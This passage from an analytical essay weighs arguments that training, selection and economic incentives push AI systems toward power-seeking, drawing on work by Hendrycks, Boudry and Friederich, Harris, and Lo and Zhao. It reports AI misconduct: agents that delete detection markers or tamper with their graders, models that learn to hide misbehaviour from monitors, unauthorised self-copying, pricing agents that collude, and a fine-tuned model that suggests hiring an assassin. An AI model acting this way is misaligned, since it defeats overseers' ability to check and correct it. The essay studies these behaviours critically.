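| After supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 25.0% | 15.8% to 35.5% |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% | 27.6% to 48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2% to 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2% to 31.6% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 5.3% to 19.7% |

Between the first version and the last, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental behaviour and 3 started. The peak at step 200 is probably exaggerated, since the neighbouring versions scored 34.2% and 38.2% and one task changes the rate by 1.3 points. Much of the rise happened before reinforcement learning began. The rate for a larger model in the same family fell from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% in the final version, but Alparslan and colleagues tested only those two versions of it.

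Some researchers suggest that rewards for correct mathematics or working code give a model little reason to gather resources or deceive anyone. Later training may also narrow the range of what it writes. If they are right, the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what developers reward, and the claim that it generally produces power-seeking would be too broad.

The evidence for the decline is weaker than it looks in the table. Alparslan and colleagues asked a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge the same responses, and report moderate agreement with GPT-4o: 68.75% on average, 55.3% at step 200 and 88.2% at the end. They take the high final figure as support for the result. But at most stages the agreement rate is almost exactly 100% minus the share of responses that GPT-4o flagged. When GPT-4o flagged 25.0%, for example, the judges agreed on 75.0%. The average difference between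 the two judges' scores at that stage was 0.303, which was also GPT-4o's average score. The obvious explanation is that Gemini gave nearly every response a score close to zero. If so, agreement rose at the end only because GPT-4o was flagging fewer responses, and the whole curve depends on GPT-4o alone.

The researchers also cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. If later versions reasoned at greater length, some of their responses may have ended before describing a plan. The benchmark measures what a model writes when a prompt describes a tempting situation. One prompt puts the model in charge of a climate conference that sceptics plan to attend, and asks for any steps that people might not immediately notice. A model that answers such a question badly may be following the prompt's suggestion. Alparslan and colleagues found that differences in the prompts' framing explained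 only about 15% of the variation in scores, but their controls would miss more complicated effects. They limit their conclusion to one model family, one benchmark and one way of judging.

### One goal or many tasks

Defenders of the optimisation argument can accept all these results. One reader of RobertM's post pointed out that the argument links coherence to the ability to plan, carry out and adapt long projects, and was never about current language models. AI companies are trying to build systems with that ability, so if today's models fail on long tasks, the companies have a strong reason to fix that.

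Companies may well succeed, but consistency within a project is different from having one aim across all projects. Another reader observed that people get better at whatever they take up without making all their interests serve one purpose. An AI agent that works on a piece of software for two days needs a goal that lasts that long, and until it finishes it has the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot to avoid being switched off. When the work ends, the developer gives the next copy a different objective.

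Thornley's theorem and the chess-robot argument could therefore apply to a system that has no lasting goals, if it cares enough about finishing its current task. An argument that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity usually needs more, such as a goal that many copies share and keep from one task to the next. Researchers could look for such a goal by giving copies of a model unrelated tasks and checking whether their unrequested actions tend to favour the same outcome. The repeated sampling that Hägele and colleagues used is a good start, but the test would have to work without a known right answer.

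## Whether selection among AI systems favours selfish traits

The evidence about inconsistent models hardly touches evolutionary arguments, which depend on which traits get a system copied, and on who does the copying.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, first argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They vary, because companies, armies and private users adapt general models to different purposes. Later systems resemble earlier ones, because developers start from existing weights or, when they train from scratch, usually reuse an architecture, data and training tasks that worked before. And people copy or imitate some systems much more than others. Hendrycks compares this with web browsers, where Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome and Microsoft now builds its own browser on Chrome's underlying technology.

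This step is sound and would fail only in unusual circumstances. Hendrycks describes one such case, in which a single careful company supplies every advanced AI system, and considers it highly improbable.

The second step is that selection tends to produce selfishness. Hendrycks calls a behaviour selfish if it helps a system to propagate, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear, since the lions that carried it would leave fewer cubs. Hendrycks expects competition between companies to have a similar effect on AI. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has every option the first agent has, plus illegal ones,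 so it will usually do better, and other companies will copy it. Altruism evolves in nature, mostly among relatives or between animals that can return favours, but Hendrycks doubts that these mechanisms will protect humans from AI systems that no longer need humans.

His definition of selfishness is broad. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves somebody without a job often counts as selfish, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, extends the word to systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors. By that standard, even spreadsheet software was selfish, because it took over work from bookkeepers. It is easy to believe that selection will favour selfish systems in this sense, but much harder to conclude from this that it will favour systems that deceive people or resist shutdown, which is the kind of selfishness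 that could cause a catastrophe.

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, so anyone reaching such extreme conclusions should build one first.

### The Price equation

Hendrycks does rely on one piece of mathematics, an equation that the geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s. It gives the change in the average value of any trait from one generation to the next:

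Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* · Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is fitness, and a bar marks an average over the population. The first term measures selection, and its covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if systems with more of the trait also leave more copies. The second term measures how the trait changes between parent and offspring. Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a system's descendants and the system itself, and E averages over the population.

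Suppose half of all AI systems carry some selfish trait. Carriers have a *z* of 1 and the others a *z* of 0, so *z̄* is the carriers' share. Carriers have a fitness of 1.2 and the others 1.0, so average fitness is 1.1. The covariance between fitness and *z* is 0.05. Dividing it by average fitness gives about 0.045, so selection raises the carriers' share by about 4.5 percentage points, from 50% to 54.5%. If developers then remove the trait from a tenth of the carriers' descendants, the share drops by about 5.5 points, more than selection added, and ends at 49.1%.

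The share of carriers stops falling at 40%, because developers have fewer carriers to correct as the trait becomes rarer. At that level, selection adds about 4.4 points and correction removes the same amount. A trait that started out very rare would climb to 40% too.

| Share of carriers' descendants that developers correct in each generation | Carriers' share in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
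| 5% | 70% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 15% | 10% |
| 17% or more | 0% |

Developers can also change the first term by giving carriers less computing power instead of editing them. If the carriers' fitness were 0.8, selection alone would cut their share from 50% to 44% in one generation.

The equation holds for any trait, including kindness, because it only divides a change into two parts. It supports Hendrycks's claim that selection applies to AI systems, but it cannot show that selfishness correlates with fitness or that selection acts faster than correction, both of which his conclusion requires.

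### Breeding and going feral

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses Lewontin's minimal conditions to show that AI systems evolve, but his prediction that they will be selfish relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals reproduce. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient breeds, partly because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding.

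The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has proposed that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit from one or two parents, variations are small and undirected, and the environment does the selecting. AI development is far from this. Companies borrow from each other's designs, a new model can differ enormously from the last one, and engineers choose changes for their expected effects. Boudry and Friederich think the most important factor is who does the selecting. Biologists usually call a species domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Today's AI systems meet this definition because people decide which models to train, release and retire.

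Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Breeders also get traits they never wanted. Bulldogs, for example, have trouble breathing because people bred them for flat faces.

Hendrycks would answer that in a competitive market nobody really controls which AI systems are selected, so companies will cut corners on safety. Boudry and Friederich reply by pointing to other risky technologies. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated, although critics had predicted that competition between suppliers would erode safety standards. But passengers hear about every crash, and engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI systems are more opaque and can go wrong in many more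 ways. They think this makes AI harder to regulate but creates no pressure towards selfishness. Their argument is less convincing for traits that customers reward without noticing. Hendrycks gives the example of a system that only appears useful, which people may adopt as readily as one that is useful.

A system might also understand how people are selecting it and hide its selfish motives. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain how selfishness evolved. They are right, although deception could explain why selfishness lasted after arising in some other way, for instance during training.

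Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about systems that copy themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do. They call such systems feral, like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. They expect that if feral systems varied and competed for computing power and money over many generations, these systems would seek dominance and fight attempts to switch them off, which they regard as a grave danger. But they add that very intelligent systems might plan their own development, in which case blind selection would not shape them.

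Researchers dispute how close AI is to that point. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and so may never see a rare catastrophic failure. The paper also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting security flaws. In an earlier paper, the three objected that farmers select animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which do not affect who is in control, while developers select AI systems for intelligence, which does.

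In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That is poor evidence about agents with passwords and bank accounts, because a chess program can only make chess moves. He responds better to the point that thousands of people modify open-weight models, noting that thousands of independent farmers and dog owners also shaped crops and dogs, and that their different tastes pulled the breeds in different directions.

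Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral one day, by accident or because somebody releases them. He accepts that they would be hard to eradicate, since any imperfect countermeasure favours the copies that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. Müller and his colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators would first need a measurable threshold for when a deployed system has become capable of evolving.

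### Systems that design their successors

Breeding is a less accurate description if AI systems design their own successors and humans decide only which designs to run. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris models this arrangement in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026).

Harris models the evolution of AI systems as a branching tree. Each point is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with a certain probability. The process never returns to an earlier point, whereas biologists often picture evolution as a population moving over a landscape by small mutations, which later mutations can undo. Humans cannot change which successors a program proposes, but they choose how much computing power each program gets, and Harris defines a program's fitness as that amount.

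In biology without mutation, the Price equation implies that average fitness never falls. When *z* is fitness, the first term is the variance of fitness divided by its mean, which cannot be negative, and the second term is zero because offspring are identical to their parents. In the example above, selection without any correction raises average fitness from 1.1 to about 1.109. Programs that redesign themselves can differ greatly from their parents, so the second term may be large and may be negative. In Harris's model, each program in a line can design a slightly worse successor until fitness reaches zero.

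Long-run success therefore depends on the fitness of a program's descendants, and its immediate success can be misleading. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's. After four, B's line is slightly larger, and it eventually makes up almost the whole population.

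Harris then shows that average fitness converges to the highest reachable value if fitness has a ceiling and the programs satisfy his main condition, η-locking. This condition requires every program to have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which keeps the same fitness and only ever makes more copies like itself. Locked copies preserve each better design the tree reaches and multiply until they crowd out everything worse. Under a weaker condition, that each program has at least a chance η of producing a successor no less fit than itself, average fitness can go up and down forever. Developers who keep the weights of their best models come fairly close to locking, but they don't reserve a fixed share of computing power for exact copies of every model.

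Harris next supposes that fitness is the sum of genuine capability and skill at deceiving human evaluators, and that programs pass on the two independently. Under locking, with a ceiling on fitness, both parts converge to their highest reachable values, however small the reward for deception. If capability can add at most 1.0 to fitness and deception at most 0.05, deception still ends up adding the full 0.05, though this may take a long time.

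The result depends heavily on deception increasing fitness. If evaluators often caught deceptive systems and cut off their computing power, selection would work against deception. Harris also leaves out communication and alliances between AI systems, as well as the possibility that people change their criteria when they notice a problem, which developers routinely do. He suggests allocating computing power by performance on automatic tests, so that deceiving a person brings no advantage, but acknowledges that systems could still learn to cheat the tests.

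### What competition does to models

Researchers can test whether competition rewards deception. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou made language models compete for audiences by writing sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about the news. Another model played the customers, voters and readers and chose between competing texts. El and Zou trained the writing models on the audience's reactions and then measured how much misleading or harmful material they produced.

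| Task | Gain from training | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% gain in vote share | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%; promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

This happened even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The percentages are relative, so a large one may reflect a low starting point, and a simulated audience may be easier to fool than real people. Still, the experiment is a problem for Boudry and Friederich. An audience that picks what it likes is acting as a breeder, and this one selected for deception because it could not check the claims. However, the experiment included no developer who finds false claims and trains them out, so it measured the selection term of the Price equation and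 left the correction term at zero.

Automatic tests have their own weakness, which is that agents can cheat on them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, coding agents rewrite their own code, and agents that do well on programming tests are more likely to produce descendants. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. Boudry calls this breeding, since humans chose the tests. But when the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool, one agent deleted the markers used to detect such reports. OpenAI saw the same behaviour on a larger scale in the 2026 evaluation that ended in the break-in at Hugging Face, where Lo and Zhao report that much of the activity of roughly 1,200 agents went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that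 graded them.

Competition can also favour generosity. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a game in which one player gives up some resources and another receives twice as much. Players had some information about how others had behaved. After each generation the richer half survived, and new agents learned from the survivors' strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative over the generations, while groups of GPT-4o agents did not, and the Claude groups finished much richer. Both models faced the same selection rule, so knowing only the rule would not have been enough to predict the result.

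### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao work out when AI systems that help people would spread. Their model, in which the copies of a lineage can all fail together and humans choose which ones to restore, gives exact thresholds. In each cycle of training and deployment, a shared failure strikes with probability *p*. A copy that helps people gives up a fraction *c* of the resources it could have spent on making more copies. After a failure, humans restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a self-serving copy with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how well they can tell the two apart. The lineage can also restore its own copies, and *h* is its capacity to do this as a fraction of the humans' capacity. If restoration is all that humans offer, selection favours lineages that help people in this share of cases:

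*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1)

The share is zero if the formula gives a negative number, and it cannot exceed one. The first part of the formula is the value of helping as insurance. The second reflects the protection a lineage gets without helping, through human mistakes or its own efforts. Suppose failures occur in 2% of cycles and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources.

| Humans judge correctly (*s*) | Lineage's own capacity (*h*) | Share of helpful behaviour |
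|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 20% |
| 95% of the time | 0 | 15% |
| 90% of the time | 0 | 8% |
| 85% of the time | 0 | 0% |
| Always | 0.10 | 10% |
| Always | 0.21 | 0% |

Helpfulness disappears when humans judge correctly less than about 85.5% of the time, or when a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as humans can. Even in the best case, selection favours helping only one time in five.

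The result changes if humans also reward helpful systems between failures, for instance with more computing power. If they judge correctly 95% of the time, a reward worth about 11% of a copy's normal resources makes up for what the copy loses by helping, and selection then favours lineages that always help. Ordinary commercial use looks more like this than like disaster recovery, which supports Boudry and Friederich as long as customers can tell which systems are helping them.

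Lo and Zhao then give reasons why favourable conditions may not last. As the number of AI systems grows, a fixed human capacity for restoring them spreads more thinly, so *h* rises without any improvement in technology. If a lineage needs fewer resources to restore itself than to win help from people, selection switches abruptly from favouring helpfulness to favouring self-reliance. People may stop checking which systems are helpful, because checking takes effort and everybody shares the benefit. Penalties for bad behaviour work only within a range, since very strong ones can increase the advantage of faking compliance or escaping control. In a 2025 experiment that Lo and Zhao cite, researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning, and strong pressure taught the models to conceal it.

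Nobody has measured *p*, *c* or *s* for real AI systems, but the model shows that Hendrycks and his critics disagree mainly about how well people can recognise helpful systems and how long those systems will need people.

### Human evolution as an analogy for training

Hendrycks claims that AI systems will themselves evolve. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares instead use human evolution as an analogy for training a single model. They point out that natural selection shaped people by how many descendants their ancestors left, yet people do not want descendants above all else. People like sweet food because sweetness used to indicate energy, but they now make sweeteners that contain almost none. They also enjoy sex but use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a network trained to score well need not want what its developers intended,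 and that nobody can easily predict what it will want instead.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope objected to an earlier version of this argument in 2023. Evolution acted on genes, which build a brain that then learns for decades, whereas training adjusts the network itself. Genes can influence what people find rewarding but cannot directly install a particular value. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have favoured people who cared about it. A language model, by contrast, learns concepts such as honesty from text before developers start rewarding honest answers.

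This weakens the analogy considerably, though its defenders can reply that understanding a goal is different from adopting it. For example, biologists understand genetic fitness, but few have as many children as they can. Developers also reward answers that look honest to an evaluator, which was the problem in El and Zou's experiment.

Evolution also had no foresight, and nobody tested early humans partway through to see whether they cared about their genes or how they would behave in a new environment. Developers can test a model in unfamiliar situations, change the training and start again, so they are more like breeders than like natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the decisive test comes when a system is powerful enough to defeat its makers, and that there is no second try. If a system's behaviour could change at that point, earlier tests may mislead. But human evolution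 gives no reason to expect such a change, so Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument for it.

Another objection is that humans have done very well by evolution's measure, since there are now more than eight billion of them. The reply is that people's desires matched genetic success mainly under past conditions. Boudry and Friederich mention, in a different context, that infant mortality and then birth rates have fallen sharply in many countries. As human abilities have grown, the gap between what people want and what would spread their genes has widened, which is the pattern that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

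*Instrumental succession* raises a different concern, that people expect advanced AI to behave like a living organism even though engineers built it and reproduction never shaped it. This is a good objection to inferring from human history that AI will have a human-like desire for power. It applies less to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because they expect AI systems to have goals that are strange to us.

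Human evolution shows that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce minds that want another, but a single case can't show how often this happens. The video-game agent that learned to run right instead of looking for the coin shows the same mismatch in a trained network. Unlike human evolution, that experiment is one researchers can repeat many times.

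## Whether economic incentives settle how AI systems behave

Most of the selection that Hendrycks and Boudry disagree about happens inside companies, which copy the AI systems that make or save them money. Economists study choices like these, and people have used economics to make two arguments about AI. One is that incentives decide which systems companies build and how much work they hand over to them, which could be true even if no AI system wanted anything. The other is that AI agents themselves respond to incentives, so a theory of how people and firms behave should also cover AI.

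### Handing over the work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system tries to seize it. In their view, the economy serves people fairly well mainly because it can't run without them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and for more than a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. A farmer and a barista help bring you coffee because they want to earn money, and you can buy it because somebody pays you for your work.

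AI could break this connection because it may replace people in nearly all mental work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people the rest. A firm that insists on strict human oversight will lose business to a rival that doesn't. A new accountant needs years of training, but a company can copy an AI accountant for the price of the computing power. Employers must follow minimum wage and safety rules for people, but few such rules apply to AI. Once people expect a job to disappear, they stop training for it, which gives employers one more reason to automate it.

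As wages shrink, people spend less, and companies have less reason to care what they want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that depends on their labour. Companies that benefit from this shift can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, so people's losses in the economy, politics and culture may reinforce each other. In the milder version of this future, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete them for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

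It is about as safe as any prediction in economics that firms will adopt cheaper and better tools. Who gets the money afterwards depends on politics. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might keep an income through shares or redistribution, but we can't predict from the incentives of individual firms whether voters will secure this while they still have the power. Even the pace of adoption is hard to derive from incentives. In a discussion paper from the labour economics institute IZA, Bick, Blandin and colleagues used surveys from 2025 and 2026 and found large gaps in AI adoption between the United States and Europe, and among European countries. Firms in all these countries can buy much the same tools.

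### Wages when AI is scarce and when it isn't

The principle of comparative advantage gives economists a reason to doubt that machines will make human labour worthless. Someone who is worse than others at every task can still earn a living at the task where the disadvantage is smallest, because the others gain more by spending their time on different tasks.

Suppose that an AI system can spend an hour on research worth $200 or use it to process 20 insurance claims. A person can process 4 claims an hour and can't do the research. If there are too few AI systems to do all the research and claims, each claim that one processes costs its owner $10 in lost research. The owner will therefore pay a person up to $10 a claim, or $40 an hour, even though the AI system is five times as fast.

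Now suppose anyone can copy the system and run each copy for $2 an hour. Companies will add copies until another hour of AI research is worth only $2. Processing a claim by machine then costs 10 cents, so nobody will pay a person more than 40 cents an hour to process claims.

| Value of an hour of AI time | Cost of one claim done by AI | Highest hourly wage for a person |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $10.00 | $40.00 |
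| $50 | $2.50 | $10.00 |
| $10 | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| $2 | $0.10 | $0.40 |

Comparative advantage holds in every row, since the person is best off processing claims and the company gains by hiring at any lower wage. It predicts who will do which job, but it doesn't set a minimum for the pay.

Lower wages need not make people poorer if AI makes everything else cheaper too. In the last row, 40 cents still pays for 4 claims, just as $40 did in the first. But wages could still fall relative to the price of things that AI can't make cheap. If the $2 pays for 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity, an hour of human work can never be worth more than 2 kilowatt-hours, which an oven can use in an hour, whatever happens to the price of power. People could therefore become unable to afford necessities even in a fast-growing economy.

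Two economists could therefore use the same principle to reach opposite conclusions about wages. Their conclusions depend on whether they assume AI capacity stays scarce, much as the minimum-wage example depended on the number of employers. A third economist could point to work that AI can't do or that the law reserves for people. If a person had to approve every claim, and cheap processing led to many more claims, wages for approving them could rise.

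### Putting AI agents into economic models

Hadfield and Koh argue against treating AI agents as if they were the people in existing economic models, though they understand the appeal. Developers train language models on economics textbooks, among much else, and in many experiments the models choose as the textbooks recommend. But Hadfield and Koh give four reasons for caution. First, there isn't enough evidence. The best model in one 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33% better than guessing on tests of economic reasoning in strategic situations. Second, AI is changing so fast that a finding about one generation may not hold for the next. Third, agents in a market react to each other, so a slight difference between AI agents and people can grow into a large difference in the outcome. Finally, training can produce behavior that nobody intended. When researchers fine-tuned a model to write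 insecure code, it also advised a user with marital troubles to consider hiring an assassin.

The evidence from 2024 is now of little use for judging current models, since GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old. But better reasoning doesn't resolve the last two objections, because a model that can work out the most profitable move may not be trying to make a profit.

### Delegating to an agent with other aims

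Principal-agent theory, which Su applied to a personal assistant, would be the natural source of predictions about AI. Economists use it to calculate agency rent, the amount an agent receives beyond what it would take to get the work done if the principal could see everything.

Suppose that an owner hires a manager for a project that succeeds 80% of the time if the manager works hard and 50% of the time otherwise. Working hard costs the manager the equivalent of $15. An owner who could observe the effort would pay $15 for it. An owner who sees only the result must offer a bonus for success. Hard work raises the chance of getting the bonus by 30 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $50. The manager then earns $40 on average, which is $25 more than the cost of working hard. This excess is called agency rent. If lazy managers succeeded only 20% of the time, laziness would be easier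 to detect, so a bonus of $25 would be enough and the rent would fall to $5. With the $50 bonus, the rent would disappear if rival managers were willing to pay $25 up front for the job.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson used principal-agent theory to argue against Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems gradually gain influence until people lose control. Hanson thought this implied enormous agency rents, which economists don't find in their large literature on delegation. He wanted anyone who considers AI radically different to argue for that view.

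Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, asked Christiano whether his scenario needed more than ordinary agency rents. He said it didn't. AI systems would collect ordinary rents for years, and the damage would come later, when they used what they had accumulated. The theory doesn't cover that stage. A manager's agency rent is the same size whether or not the manager later uses the bonus to harm the owner.

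Carlier and Davidson also considered the scenario in which a very intelligent system does something disastrous that its designers never thought of. Nearly all principal-agent models rule out this danger by assuming that the principal knows every action available to the agent. A few models include a principal who is unaware of some of these actions, but their conclusions follow almost directly from what the modeller assumes the agent can do. Even after consulting specialists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that a court will enforce the contract. Small changes in a model can reverse its results.

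Hanson replied that people can complain about unproved assumptions in any theory in any field. That is true, but Carlier and Davidson's complaint was more specific: economists had hardly studied situations where the principal is weaker than its agent. The literature therefore doesn't justify either reassurance or predictions of disaster about those situations. Carlier and Davidson thought new models could still help with the narrower question of how much rent AI systems would collect. Difficult tasks should raise that rent, while the ease of copying an AI system should lower it by increasing competition.

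They expected little to change if an AI agent received computing power instead of a wage. This assumes that the agent wants computing power for itself, and Su's experiment gives reason to check, since the promise of a bonus made no clear difference. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues more persuasively that the costs of delegation carry over to AI but the standard remedy of incentive pay does not. An agent told to resolve customers' complaints quickly may close them unresolved, because it follows the instruction as written. It may also act on a seller's web page that the agent's owner never sees. Paying the agent more would not help in either case. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) defends a wider use of the theory, on the grounds that AI agents have hidden information and sometimes hidden goals. This is reasonable for systems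 that have goals of their own, but the theory cannot predict much until somebody finds out what those goals are.

### Pricing programs that stopped competing

Pricing is a good test of whether economists can predict AI conduct, because they know exactly what the incentives are. In a standard simulated market, two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make, and customers may buy from either or from neither. The demand formula gives these profits for every 100 potential customers:

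| Prices | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.30 | $22.30 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $33.70 | $33.70 |
| A cuts to $1.66 while B stays at $1.92 | $41.20 | $20.10 |

If the firms set prices only once, theory predicts $1.47, the only price at which neither firm gains by changing. At $1.92 they would together earn as much as a monopolist that owned both, but each could earn more by cutting its price. If they compete every day, a firm that cuts its price from $1.92 gains $7.50 once. If its rival responds by charging $1.47 forever, the firm then earns $11.40 a day less than it would have at the high price. High prices can therefore last if both firms value each day's profit at least about 0.4 times as much as the previous day's. Economic theory allows either outcome, and many in between.

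Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let programs find their own prices in such a market using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a score for each price in each situation. It usually charges the price with the best score but sometimes tries another at random. After each round, it uses the Bellman equation to adjust the score of the price it just charged. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate.

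The pricing programs studied by Calvano and colleagues learned to charge well above the competitive level, though somewhat below the monopoly level. When one program cut its price, it set off a period of low prices before both gradually returned to the higher ones. Prices were lower with more competitors, but collusion remained substantial with three or four firms. The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behavior, and the researchers left open how much that limits the danger in real markets.

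Language models take less time. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave pairs of GPT-4 agents 300 rounds in the same kind of market and told each to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues later found the same result with GPT-5.2.

Fish and colleagues also compared two sets of instructions. One repeated that the agent should protect long-run profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Agents with the first set charged much higher prices, sometimes even above the monopoly level, and wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war, and continued from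 there. Prices rose substantially. When asked, agents with the first set also said that lower prices sell more, so the wording changed what the agents emphasized without giving either group new information.

### Punishment or poor learning?

High prices don't prove collusion in the economist's sense, which requires a strategy of rewards and punishments. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which some programs had no memory of past actions and considered only immediate profit. These programs couldn't punish rivals, yet they restricted output even more than the others did, probably because they had failed to learn their most profitable strategy.

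Several later accounts attribute high prices to how programs learn. A Q-learning program updates the score only for the price it has just charged. If two programs happen to do well at a high price, their scores for lower prices can stay out of date, and programs that seldom experiment may keep charging the high one. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) discusses this "spontaneous coupling" and a proof that it doesn't occur when the programs update all their scores together. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a different process, in which prices become fixed once the programs stop experimenting.

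More conventional software can reach the same result. Suppose two firms each estimate demand from their own past prices and ignore their rival's. If both raise prices at about the same time, neither loses many customers, and each may conclude that its customers don't mind paying more. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that prices can start moving together like this even when firms run their initial price experiments independently. Related studies, in which firms keep varying their prices at random, find that prices fall to the competitive level unless something else links the firms.

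These explanations matter for regulators, because if learning causes the high prices, a different updating rule could lower them without changing what the firms earn at any given price. Instructions can also lower the prices that language models set. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that a simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, below the competitive equilibrium and close to cost. The firms could have earned more by charging more, so their incentives can't explain the change. The paper also reports that high prices were harder to sustain when the agents differed in patience, but not when they differed only in model size.

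Incentives have better predicted that firms would buy this software. Fish and colleagues cite Adams and co-authors (2026), who found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI had grown more than tenfold since 2010 and that profit margins had risen faster at the firms that adopted it. Hadfield and Koh cite evidence of something like collusion after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017.

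### Machines that copy themselves

Economists' best-known argument for markets is the first welfare theorem, which proves that under certain conditions a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The usual conditions include that everything people care about has a price and that no buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, adds the rarely stated condition that whoever makes a choice is also the person whose welfare it affects. An AI shopping agent whose aims differ from its owner's breaks this condition, though Perrier proves that a version of the theorem still holds if somebody accounts for the cost of the difference.

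*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes a market in which the theorem fails completely. Each firm owns a machine whose software determines how many copies the machine makes of itself. The rest of the machine's output becomes goods for people. A well-behaved machine makes one copy, enough to replace itself, but occasionally an error produces a greedy machine that makes more. Firms decide how much electricity to give their machines, but they can't change the software.

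If buyers can read the machines' software, the market can contain greedy machines. These machines sell for nothing, so a firm that owns one loses money by running it at full power and gives it less electricity. If buyers can't tell machines apart, greedy ones receive as much electricity as the rest and multiply faster. The only stable outcome is then an economy in which machines make only more machines and people have nothing to consume.

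In reality, buyers would probably have some information about how a machine behaves. Ely and Szentes suppose buyers can see, with some error, how many copies the seller's machine made. A greedy machine's line grows if the number of copies it makes, multiplied by the chance that they pass as normal, is more than one. Suppose the error is never more than 0.1 copies and buyers scrap any machine whose record a well-behaved machine could not have produced. The table shows how many copies survive per machine for different distributions of the error.

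| Copies made per machine | Survivors if large errors are rarer than small ones | Survivors if all errors are equally common |
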